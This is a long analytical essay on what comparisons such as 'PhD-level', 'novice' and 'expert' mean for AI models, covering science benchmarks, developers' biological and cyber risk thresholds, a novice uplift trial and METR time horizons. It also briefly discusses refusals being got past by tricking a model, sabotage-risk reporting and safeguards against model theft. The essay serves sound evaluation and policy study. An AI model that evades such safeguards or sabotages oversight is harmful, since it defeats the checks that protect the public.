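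The label "smart high-schooler" was too vague to test against results in competition mathematics. Aschenbrenner wrote that GPT-4 could reason through difficult problems from high-school contests. But OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that GPT-4o, a later version, solved an average of only 1.8 out of 15 problems on the 2024 AIME, an exam for the best young mathematicians in the United States. Many smart high-schoolers would do no better, so a reader who knew only the label could have expected either success on difficult contest problems or a score this low.

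Most of Kannegieter's examples describe models that developers have since replaced. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98.5 per cent on the original ARC puzzles and 95 per cent on a harder second set. Kannegieter cited low ARC scores as evidence that models match patterns without learning rules, a claim that now needs different evidence. Models still invent facts, but less often. On an internal test, OpenAI reports a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent for Astra, compared with 12.2 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

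Models still fail some easy questions. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* mentions a grade-school arithmetic problem that GPT-5.5 Pro, another recent model, regularly gets wrong. The problem is something of a trick question, though, and people get it wrong too.

### What a doctorate is evidence of

Three objections to "PhD-level" rest on different ideas of what the degree shows. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the label "nonsense" at a conference in September 2025. According to Windows Central's *Google DeepMind CEO dismisses claims of PhD-level AI as "nonsense"*, he accepted that models had some capabilities at that level, but said that general intelligence would mean performing at PhD level "across the board". He said that chatbots still gave wrong answers to questions phrased in a certain way and couldn't keep learning after training.

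No person performs at PhD level in every field. Someone with a doctorate in chemistry may know nothing about medieval law. The demand for breadth is therefore fair only as a reply to people who claim breadth, as Altman and Musk had. The demand for consistency is easier to justify, because people rely on consistency when they consult an expert. A chemist who can explain a reaction can still explain it when a student asks in different words. Hassabis runs a competitor of OpenAI, but this argument doesn't depend on his motives. The philosopher Carissa Véliz questioned OpenAI's own motives, telling the BBC that the launch of GPT-5 might be mostly marketing.

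The biologist Claus Wilke, quoted on the statistics blog FlowingData, argues that a PhD takes tenacity more than exceptional intelligence. He thinks a model can be as tenacious as someone will pay for it to be, but that it lacks the ability to reflect on its own thinking and to build an accurate picture of a research topic and correct it over time. Doctoral students also work at the edge of current knowledge, with facts that few people have encountered or written about. FlowingData adds that most people don't want a PhD-level assistant, because PhD-level work raises more questions and takes five to seven years to produce an uncertain result.

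Given Wilke's description, a test with an answer key can't establish that a model could earn a doctorate, because whoever wrote the key already knew the answers. His claim that models can't reason or reflect is harder to assess because he gives no test for it. Researchers can test his claim about unfamiliar problems by giving models questions that nobody has answered, and some have begun to do so.

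In Computational Complexity's *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?* (2025), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow proposed a definition that is easier to apply: "the ability to understand a (well-presented) research paper or talk in the field". Many doctoral programmes test this in an oral exam, where students answer questions about papers they have read. Fortnow gave GPT-5 two recent papers on Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network. One paper showed that the algorithm was optimal and the other that it was not, so the model had to explain how both could be right. He found the answers more technical than he would have liked but thought GPT-5 would probably have passed.

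A reader of the blog pointed out a weakness in this test. An oral exam works for people because they can't remember a large amount of material without understanding it. A model might be able to, in which case the same answers would be weaker evidence of understanding. Another reader noted that the newer paper cites the older one, which makes the two papers easier to reconcile.

Fortnow's definition deliberately leaves out original research, although a PhD requires it. As of September 2025, he had not gotten a language model to make real progress on an open question and had seen few examples of others succeeding. He concluded that models might have PhD-level expertise but could not replace the students who do the research.

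"PhD-level" can mean that a model answers questions written by PhDs, that it does tasks that take a researcher days, or that it carries a project through to a sound result. The evidence differs across these meanings and across fields.

### Answering questions written by PhDs

Most claims of the first kind rest on GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A). David Rein and colleagues paid specialists in biology, physics and chemistry to write multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. A second specialist in the same field answered each question and commented on it, the writer revised it, and a third specialist answered the new version. Finally, three skilled people from other fields tried the question with unrestricted access to the web, to test whether the answer could be found just by searching. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*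 (2026) reports that they spent over half an hour per question on average and got 34 per cent right.

The specialists who checked the questions held a PhD in the relevant field or were studying for one, and they got 65 per cent right. That score can understate their knowledge, because a faulty question can also cause a disagreement, as one of GPQA's creators explains in a post on an NYU blog. Specialists admitted a clear mistake in a quarter of the cases where they chose a different answer from the question writer's. Those mistakes account for about 9 of the 35 percentage points of disagreement, so specialists and writers agreed, or would have agreed without the mistake, on about 74 per cent of the questions. Up to 26 per cent of the original questions might therefore have been faulty.

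Developers normally report results on GPQA Diamond, the 198 questions that passed the strictest filter. A question passed if most of the non-specialists got it wrong and either both specialists got it right or one did and the other made a demonstrable mistake.

This filter makes it difficult to say how well PhDs do on Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives 65 per cent, but that figure is for the full set, before questions that specialists disagreed about were removed. The same specialists' results on Diamond would be no better as a baseline, because Diamond includes only questions that at least one of the two answered correctly. Their score must therefore be between 50 and 100 per cent, whatever they knew. *Situational Awareness* gives about 80 per cent for PhDs in their own field, which is probably a figure of this kind.

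A fair human baseline requires testing new people, which OpenAI did when it tested o1 in 2024. They scored just under 70 per cent, according to a press report in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. The model scored 78 per cent overall and 93 per cent in physics, so its average across chemistry and biology must have been below 78 per cent. OpenAI cautioned that this did not make o1 more capable than a person with a PhD in every respect.

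GPT-4 scored 39 per cent when the benchmark came out. OpenAI reports 96.0 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, or about eight wrong answers out of 198, and Artificial Analysis independently measured 96.3 per cent. Both results are well above every estimate for individual specialists, so "PhD-level" now understates how well the model answers short written questions in these three sciences.

The people in that comparison worked quickly, however. GPQA budgeted about 15 minutes for each specialist's attempt at a question. Every Diamond question had been solved by at least one specialist, so a few of them working together would probably come close to full marks. The benchmark can show that a model beats single experts who are short of time, but not that the model knows more than the field does.

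If 26 per cent of Diamond were faulty, a scientist who answered every sound question correctly and guessed at the rest would score about 80 per cent on average. A score of 96 per cent therefore suggests that the filter removed most of the faulty questions. Models may also have become good at working out what a question's writer meant. One physics question asked for the Kraus operators of a quantum state, although only processes acting on states have such operators. One expert noticed the error but still said what the question should have asked, and another said that a solver could find the intended answer by elimination. A third possibility is that some answers were in the training data, because the questions are public.

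GPQA also no longer separates strong models from weaker ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a small, cheap model from Google, is within a point of Astra. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of complex tasks that a model carries out by typing commands on a computer, it scored 19.1 per cent and Astra 57.9. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* says that the company has stopped running the test on new models. OpenAI's results on other scientific tests vary much more, in per cent:

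| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics problems) | 83.0 | 97.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (physics, chemistry and biology) | 94.6 | 96.0 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (research workflows) | 22.4 | 64.6 |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9 | 60.3 |
| MedChemBench (medicinal chemistry) | 47.4 | 49.3 |
| GeneBench Pro (genetics) | 32.3 | 37.1 |

The tests differ in difficulty and the table has no human scores, so 37.1 per cent on GeneBench Pro doesn't show that Astra is worse than a geneticist, who might score 20 or 90. Changes between models are easier to interpret. Astra improved greatly on its predecessor in mathematics and research workflows, but hardly at all on the three tests in biology and medicinal chemistry. A reader who inferred its skill in genetics from its GPQA score would have missed this. None of these tests covers history, law or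 the other subjects that "PhD-level expert in anything" includes.

### Doing tasks that take a researcher days

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. That month, it announced that it had succeeded by its own measurements. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher, which would set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision, according to Fortune (2026).

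OpenAI called GPT-5 a PhD-level expert in 2025 and a more capable system an intern a year later. The labels are compatible because Altman was describing a conversation, while the later announcement was about work. But anyone who placed both labels on the same scale would conclude that OpenAI's systems had become less capable.

How often the intern needs human help gives some idea of how independent it is. eWeek reports that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Interventions matter more as tasks get longer. If a five-day task were like five separate one-day tasks, each with an even chance of needing help, the chance of finishing it without help would be one in 32. Real tasks don't divide so neatly, and an agent that has got through the first day may be more likely to get through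 the second. OpenAI's definition does allow for help, since the intern works under direction.

The figure doesn't prove that the agents fall short of doctoral students, because there is no human figure to compare it with. Students also ask questions, and a supervisor who answers one in the course of a day hasn't taken over the work. The statistic covers only successful tasks, so it doesn't measure how often the agents failed altogether. The average also includes older models, and six months is a long time in this field, so the newest may need less help.

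Only a small part of the work was high-level planning. Most of it was coding, running evaluations, fixing research infrastructure and monitoring experiments. Doctoral students in AI spend much of their time on these tasks, but a student who did nothing else would not get a degree.

It is also unclear how much the intern has contributed to OpenAI's research. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, rising along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But the supply of computing power grew substantially over the same period, and researchers with more of it would have run more experiments anyway. More experiments also don't necessarily produce more discoveries.

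OpenAI's claim concerns AI research at one company, where the work happens on computers and the agents can use all of the company's tools. For other sciences, the best evidence in OpenAI's results is Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 research workflows written and reviewed by experts in the life, physical, earth, mathematical and engineering sciences. Astra scored 64.6 per cent, up from 22.4 for the previous model, which suggests that the skills carry over to computer work in other fields. However, a program checks the outcome of each workflow, so the correct outcome is already known, and none of the tasks involves handling a sample or an instrument. How well days of human work serve as a measure is a separate question, which also applies to METR's time horizons.

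### Carrying a project to a sound result

Evidence that models can contribute to finished research is strongest in mathematics. Mathematicians believe that infinitely many pairs of primes are only 2 apart, like 11 and 13, but nobody has proved it. They have proved that infinitely many pairs lie within some larger distance and tried to reduce that distance. The best figure stood at 246 for more than a decade, until Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240. OpenAI says that Astra then helped lower it to 186. In work on unusually large gaps between primes, Astra also improved part of a formula that had not changed in more than 80 years.

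These are new answers to questions that specialists had worked on for a long time. They meet Wilke's condition that research takes place at the edge of human knowledge, and they go beyond anything Fortnow could get from a model a year earlier. A doctoral student who proved either result would have the core of a thesis. It is uncertain how much of the work was Astra's. "Helped" could mean that it found the decisive idea or that it carried out calculations for someone who had. OpenAI has published the proofs with shortened records of the model's reasoning.

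A computer can do part of that work by checking each step of a proof written in a programming language such as Lean. But a Lean proof establishes only the statement as written in Lean. A mathematician still has to confirm that the statement matches the theorem the paper claims, and judge whether the theorem is new and worth knowing.

OpenAI claims less for its AI research intern. A system can meet OpenAI's definition by completing well-defined tasks, without taking a question through to a finding. eWeek contrasts the intern with an AI researcher that pursues scientific ideas independently, and describes the intern as closer to a way for human researchers to get more work done in parallel.

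Part of the difference between the two fields is how people check results. A proof is either right or wrong, and developers can train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check. In machine learning, an experiment can run without errors and still compare the wrong things, or leave open an explanation that the researcher should have ruled out. No program can reliably detect this, so the researcher has to notice it, often halfway through a project, and change the plan. This is close to the ability that Wilke thought was missing.

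In biology and chemistry, a result may also require months in a laboratory. OpenAI says only that Astra can use specialised software to inspect data and help researchers decide what to investigate next. This is useful, but it isn't evidence that the model can complete a project in those fields.

In most of these cases people also chose the problem. How close together primes can be is an old and famous question, and OpenAI's intern works under human direction. Doctoral students usually get help choosing a problem at first, but by the end they should be able to recognise a question that is worth several years of work and that they have some chance of answering. In OpenAI's timetable, that ability comes with the automated researcher it hopes to have in 2028.

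## Novices and experts as thresholds in AI risk policies

AI developers' risk policies also compare models with people, but there the comparisons have practical consequences. The policies set capability thresholds at which a developer has to strengthen its safeguards, and many of these thresholds refer to a "novice", an "expert" or a "world-leading specialist". If a developer decides that a model has reached a threshold, it may have to limit who can use the model, guard it more closely against theft or hold back its development.

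AI risk policies use labels like "novice" and "expert" to describe either the person a model helps or the person whose ability it matches. For example, a model might enable a novice to do something that used to require training, whereas "PhD-level" describes the model's own ability. Developers often test how much a model helps novices by measuring whether it matches experts. This assumes that a model with an expert's answers gives a novice an expert's abilities.

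### The person helped and the person equalled

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. In the first two areas, a model that reaches the High threshold needs strong safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical threshold in any of the three areas also needs them during development.

In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field, and help counts only if it goes beyond what tools available in 2021 could provide. Critical means that a model either enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or can complete the whole process on its own once connected to the right equipment.

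In these thresholds, "novice" and "expert" describe the people a model helps. To help a novice, a model has to provide information the novice lacks, which may be common knowledge among specialists. To help an expert do something new, it usually has to offer something the expert lacks. A model could therefore answer every question as well as an expert and still fall short of the threshold for helping experts.

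For AI research, OpenAI uses the other sense. A model is High if, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, it helps them as much as giving each one a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. One sign of the Critical level is an agent that does a research scientist's job better than people do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company's flagship model does not reach High in this area. OpenAI announced its "research intern" in the same month, and the two statements are compatible if an intern ranks below a mid-career engineer.

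OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds list things a model can do, such as carrying out an entire attack on a reasonably well-protected target, without naming a person to compare it to. This makes them closer to the criterion-referenced scores that record which tasks a child passed.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which *CB Threat Models*, a summary of material about an earlier Claude model, calls CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 concerns known weapons and applies to a model that significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. CB-2 concerns new weapons, and its definition includes both a team that the model helps and a specialist whom it replaces.

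The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also uses both senses. Its weapons threshold applies to a model that could help actors with low to medium resources, while one of its AI research thresholds applies to a model that could do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, grades cybersecurity tasks by the experience a person would need to do them, with tiers such as apprentice, practitioner and expert. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI said that models completed about half of the apprentice-level tasks and that it had tested the first model to complete expert-level ones, which typically require more than ten years' experience. The tiers do not set rules for safeguards, and they do not measure whether an apprentice who used the model would perform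 like an expert.

| Threshold or tier | Who or what it names | Sense |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology: High | Novice | Helped |
| OpenAI, biology: Critical | Expert, or the whole process without people | Helped, or a task |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity: High and Critical | Kinds of attack | A task |
| OpenAI, AI research: High | Mid-career research engineer | Equalled |
| OpenAI, AI research: Critical | Research scientist, or progress at five times the 2024 rate | Surpassed, or an outcome |
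| Anthropic: CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Helped |
| Anthropic: CB-2 | Well-resourced team and world-leading specialist | Team helped, specialist equalled |
| Anthropic, AI research | All its researchers and research engineers, or doubled progress | Equalled, or an outcome |
| Google DeepMind, weapons | Actors with low to medium resources | Helped |
| Google DeepMind, AI research | Any team at Google working to improve AI | Equalled |
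| AISI, cybersecurity | Apprentice, practitioner, expert | Equalled |

### Thresholds that name a team

Several thresholds describe a group, because someone who wants to cause harm may have help. In CB-2, the group might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from leading universities. A model reaches the threshold if such a team could use it to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic gives a few hundred as an example of a small number, and defines "otherwise" as a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

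The team in this definition already has PhDs, so a model that only matched a typical PhD holder would add little to it. "PhD-level" results on a science test are therefore weak evidence that a model has reached CB-2. Testing the threshold directly would require a norm group of world-leading specialists, but there are only hundreds of them, and they disagree about open questions in their own fields.

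The group named in Anthropic's thresholds has changed several times. According to Anthropic (2026), a threshold added in March 2025 concerned help to moderately resourced state programmes. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, a later version concerned help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and the May 2026 revision replaced this with the ability to substitute for a world-leading specialist. ConductAtlas adds that Anthropic calls the revision a clarification.

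The change also makes the threshold depend partly on whom a model can match, whereas before it depended mainly on whom the model could help. A model that saved an expert-backed team months of reading and planning, but could not replace the team's most important member, would help significantly without meeting the current definition. Almost any useful tool helps experts to some extent, and a threshold that every search engine nearly meets is hard to apply. That is a good reason for the change, but the new definition is also harder to meet.

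Anthropic's threshold for AI research is broader still. A model reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also reached if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in part because of automated research. According to the July version of the policy, a steady pace of progress would not count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI tools. Anthropic admits that it has had difficulty making this threshold measurable.

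An earlier threshold for AI research, the automation of entry-level work, was also hard to judge. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling out the threshold with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. The company therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model without waiting for a model to cross the threshold.

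### Question tests with expert baselines

Developers cannot ethically test whether a novice could make a weapon, so they look for skills whose absence would be an obstacle. OpenAI assumes that one of the main obstacles is a lack of practical laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work rather than reading about it. It gives models four written tests of these skills and compares their scores with scientists' scores.

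The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and gives four to ten statements about it. The test-taker has to select every true statement and no false ones. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1 per cent, although SecureBio gave them questions in their own specialities and let them use the internet.

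These are the results for GPT-6 Astra, in per cent. The last column counts every refusal to answer as a correct answer:

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra | Refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 31 | 55.8 | 63.1 |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 54 | 41.4 | 45.4 |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80 | 63.3 | 90.0 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4 | 48.4 | 63.5 |

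For three of the tests, the threshold is the 80th percentile of scores among the experts who took each test. Nineteen experts took ProtocolQA and twelve took TroubleshootingBench. With only twelve experts, the 80th percentile depends on the top two or three scores. For the tacit-knowledge test, the threshold is the score the experts would get as a group if they gave their most common answer to each question. A group that votes usually does better than its typical member.

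The virology scores would be closer together under a different marking scheme. Suppose each question had five statements, all of which had to be judged correctly to earn the mark, and a test-taker had the same independent chance of judging each one correctly. The experts' score of 22 per cent would then require judging 74 per cent of statements correctly, because 0.74⁵ is 0.22. Astra's score of 56 per cent would require 89 per cent. Astra would still be clearly ahead, but its higher score does not mean that it knows two and a half times as much virology as the experts.

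Refusals make a large difference on the tacit-knowledge test. Astra's score of 63.3 per cent is 38 correct answers out of 60. The adjusted score also counts as correct the 16 questions that it declined to answer fully. OpenAI uses the adjusted score as a cautious upper limit, since someone who got past the model's training might obtain the missing answers. Astra got 86 per cent of the 44 questions it answered right, so it might well have passed the threshold of 80 per cent without refusals, although it may have refused the questions it would have found hardest.

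Astra and human scientists also differ in which test they do better on. ProtocolQA uses published procedures with glaring errors, while TroubleshootingBench uses subtler errors in procedures that scientists wrote from their own practice. The 80th-percentile scientist scores 54 per cent on ProtocolQA and 36.4 per cent on TroubleshootingBench, but Astra scores higher on TroubleshootingBench than on ProtocolQA. The comparison is rough because different scientists took the two tests. Still, a single label such as "expert" would hide the fact that Astra scores below good scientists on the test they find easier.

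OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology because it passed three of the four thresholds, counting refusals as successes. OpenAI calls the decision precautionary and says that laboratory studies of uplift could change it. Uplift is how much more people can achieve with a model than without it. The High threshold is about uplift for novices, but the question tests compare a model with scientists.

*CB Threat Models* takes a similar step. It reports that Claude Mythos Preview probably crossed CB-1, partly because the model's information saves even experts substantial time. Novices may need that information more than experts do, but they may also be less able to use it.

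### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested uplift directly. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a set of tasks that together resembled work with viruses. Some participants, chosen at random, could use language models, while the rest had only the internet. The team planned its analysis in advance, and the investigators did not know which group each participant was in.

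The main outcome was whether a participant completed the whole workflow. Four of the 77 people in the group with language models did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent).

The trial found no benefit from the models, but too few people succeeded to rule one out. The 95 per cent range for the difference in success rates runs from roughly nine percentage points in favour of the internet to six in favour of the models, so the result is compatible with models nearly doubling the success rate.

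The group with the models had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with the models and 55.3 per cent without. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data in an analysis they had not planned beforehand, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or made it more than two and a half times as likely. People with the models also tended to get further through the tasks they did not finish.

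OpenAI's o3, a model from the same period, scored 43.8 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test when the test came out in April 2025. It outperformed 94 per cent of the expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. If a model's test score predicted how much it helps users, novices with such a model should have done considerably better than novices with a search engine.

The novices may have lacked practical skills that a written answer can't supply. A novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it accurately and then carry out the advice without much practice. In the question tests, an expert has already written the description. Exam questions similarly didn't require models to interview patients, which they did poorly in the medical trial.

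The trial most likely still shows a modest benefit from the models people could use in mid-2025. Astra appeared more than a year later, and novices may also have become better at working with models. The result is good evidence that a model can beat experts on a test without turning novices into experts, but poor evidence about how much current models help, which only a new trial could measure. A trial takes months to prepare and run, so its results will usually be about models that developers have already replaced.

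### When one step out of five is weak

The trial had a high success rate on one task and a very low one on the whole workflow. This is normal for work in which every step has to succeed. Suppose a project has five steps, and a model succeeds at four of them 95 per cent of the time but at the fifth only 10 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the project is

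0.95⁴ × 0.10 = 0.81 × 0.10 = 0.08

or about 8 per cent. Yet the model's average success rate across the steps is 78 per cent. An expert who succeeds at each step 70 per cent of the time has a lower average but completes the project 17 per cent of the time, twice as often as the model. A test with equal numbers of questions about each step would therefore rate the model above the expert, and anyone who read the rating as a forecast of complete projects would get the order wrong.

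The result changes when a person can supply the weak step. The next table gives three invented people and assumes that each of them uses the model for every step at which it is better and gets the full benefit of its ability:

| Person | Steps 1–4, each | Step 5 | Project alone | Project with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 30% | 10% | 0.08% | 8% |
| Specialist in step 5 | 30% | 90% | 0.7% | 73% |
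| All-round expert | 90% | 90% | 59% | 73% |

The novice and the specialist both become about a hundred times as likely to succeed, but the novice still fails more than nine times out of ten. The specialist goes from almost certain failure to probable success. That matches the all-round expert, who gains much less because they started with a better chance.

Neither "novice" nor "expert" describes a specialist well. Someone with a science degree and years of practice at one technique might count as having a basic technical background in the rest of the project. Two people who fit a policy's definition of a novice could therefore gain very different amounts from the same model. A trial that recruited only people without laboratory experience would miss those who gained most.

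An average can also make a model look weaker than it is. A model that succeeds at each of the first four steps 30 per cent of the time and at the fifth 90 per cent of the time has an average of 42 per cent, and would get a novice through the project less than 1 per cent of the time. A team that succeeds at each of the first four steps 90 per cent of the time, but at the fifth only 10 per cent of the time, would complete the project 7 per cent of the time on its own and 59 per cent of the time with the model's help on the fifth step. CB-2 describes this situation, in which a well-resourced team lacks one scarce specialist.

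The example is simplified. Real steps are not independent, since a careful worker is likely to do well at all of them, and people rarely get the full benefit of a model's ability. People can also try again. Someone who can recognise when the fifth step has failed, and has the resources to make ten attempts, has a 65 per cent chance of completing it even if each attempt has only a 10 per cent chance of success. Money and patience can partly make up for a missing skill, which is another reason for policies to distinguish between individuals and well-resourced groups.

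OpenAI avoids part of the problem by testing the steps it thinks would stop a novice, rather than averaging over all of biology, and by reporting each test separately. But a written test of a practical step measures only whether a model can explain what to do. If novices struggle to carry out the step, a model can score 100 per cent without making the step any easier for them.

For the Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI compares the model's predictions with laboratory measurements, most of them unpublished, rather than comparing the model with people. It uses a version of the model that does not refuse to make such predictions. On one of these tests, a simple baseline that uses a specialised program reaches a correlation of 0.288 with the measured ranking. On experts' advice, OpenAI has provisionally set the threshold at 0.6. Astra was below the threshold on all four current tests, so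 OpenAI did not treat it as Critical. The tests cover one suspected obstacle, the design of something new, and OpenAI expects to change both the methods and the thresholds as it learns more.

### Astra and the Critical threshold in cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, a developer can observe a complete attack because the model works entirely on computers and the target can be a copy the tester owns. Long simulated tasks of this kind automatically account for weak steps, since a model that can't complete one of the steps doesn't reach the end.

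OpenAI's assessment changed quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported in December that GPT-5 had scored 27 per cent in August on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system, and that a later model had scored 76 per cent in November. The company said it would plan as though each new model could reach High. It first treated a model as High in February 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that, based on internal results and expert assessments, the company could no longer rule out Critical for Astra.

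On 1 September it decided that Astra had reached the threshold, the first of its models to do so. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on a public benchmark of known flaws. Because the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recently published flaws, and Astra did much better on it than its predecessor. In later assessments led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

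This evidence supports a claim about the threshold much more directly than a question test supports a claim about novices, because the model did the kind of thing that the threshold describes. The decision still required judgement. The definition refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI gives one browser and one operating system as examples. OpenAI also doesn't say how much the experts who led the assessments contributed, although the definition excludes human intervention. Given the harm a wrong decision could cause, the evidence is a reasonable basis for treating the model as Critical, but it does not measure how many systems Astra could break into.

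A threshold defined by tasks also leaves out who could use the capability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate policy, takes the user into account by defining the risk partly as lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors. A model that completes an attack from a general goal lowers those barriers a long way, because its user has to supply little more than the goal. A model that needs a skilled operator at one stage might pass many of the same tests but be of little use to most people.

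The *Preparedness Framework* of 2025 says OpenAI will halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and that these now reduce the risk enough. It released the model on 3 September, initially limiting access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

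### Why policies name people

The best argument for thresholds that refer to kinds of people is that a test score alone doesn't show who could do harm with a model. Many millions of people have an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, whereas CB-2 concerns a kind of specialist that may number only in the hundreds. If a capability that was limited to those specialists becomes available to people with undergraduate degrees, the chance that someone misuses it rises, even if most people never would.

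The people named in a threshold also determine which safeguards make sense. For CB-1, Anthropic recommends that developers protect against individuals and fairly small teams, for example by making it hard to trick the model into helping and by preventing opportunistic theft. For CB-2, the same kinds of protection should withstand well-funded and well-staffed groups, which could put far more effort into stealing a model or getting round its restrictions. A security team could not tell which attackers to prepare for from a label such as "55.8 per cent on a virology test".

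Thresholds that refer to novices or experts also let developers act before the evidence is complete. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected some successors to o3 to reach a High rating in biology because they could give novices uplift. According to Axios, OpenAI gave ChatGPT Agent that rating the next month. The trial by Hong and colleagues had just begun. Waiting for its result would have meant releasing several models without the additional safeguards, and the eventual result was too imprecise to settle the matter.

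For a precaution of this kind, question tests mainly have to show when a model is too weak to matter. They don't have to predict a novice's success accurately. A model that could answer few of the virology questions would probably be a poor adviser, but one that outscores most virologists might be a good one. That possibility is enough to justify safeguards if the burden they impose is moderate. The burden falls largely on legitimate researchers whose questions the model refuses, and it grows if developers use the same loose evidence to justify stricter measures, such as stopping development.

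The uncertainty can also work against precaution. *Anthropic's CB-2 gap*, a gentic.news article, argues that when a developer requires positive evidence of a capability, difficulty in measuring it makes "not crossed" the likely verdict. According to the article, the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 puts them at CB-1 but not CB-2. The card also says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

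The two statements are consistent under the current wording, because giving a team significant help is not the same as replacing a world-leading specialist. The earlier wording was about assisting expert-backed teams, so the verdict would have been harder to defend under it, though that would have depended on the kind of weapon involved. A reader who knows only that the models are "below CB-2" could easily conclude, contrary to Anthropic's findings, that they offer little to skilled groups.

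The verdict made less practical difference than the labels suggest, because Anthropic introduced protective measures for both kinds of weapon. According to gentic.news, it had done something similar in 2025, when it activated stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 while still unsure whether the model needed them. The article recommends intermediate warning levels that would require some action before a model reaches a threshold as demanding as CB-2. Anthropic says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible for AI research. For CB-2, one such level could be a measured improvement in how well expert-backed teams perform a single harmless step. A trial could test this without finding a world-leading specialist for comparison.

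## Skilled-human time as a scale: METR's time horizon

Measuring a model by an amount of work avoids having to decide who counts as a novice or a specialist. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, does this with the time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For OpenAI's o3 it was about 110 minutes. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and METR's chart of them became a common reference in arguments about how fast AI is advancing.

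### From timed tasks to a curve

The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that they take people between one second and 16 hours. METR gets most of these times by hiring professionals, generally giving them the same instructions and tools as the model, and asking them to work as fast as they can, according to its page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours.

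The model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success, t the human time, h the 50% horizon and β the steepness of the curve. The formula is close to the Rasch model, with the logarithm of human time in place of an item's difficulty. Difficulty in the Rasch model is estimated from the test-takers' results, whereas METR bases it on how long people take, and so assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for an AI model.

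### The curve for Claude Opus 4.5

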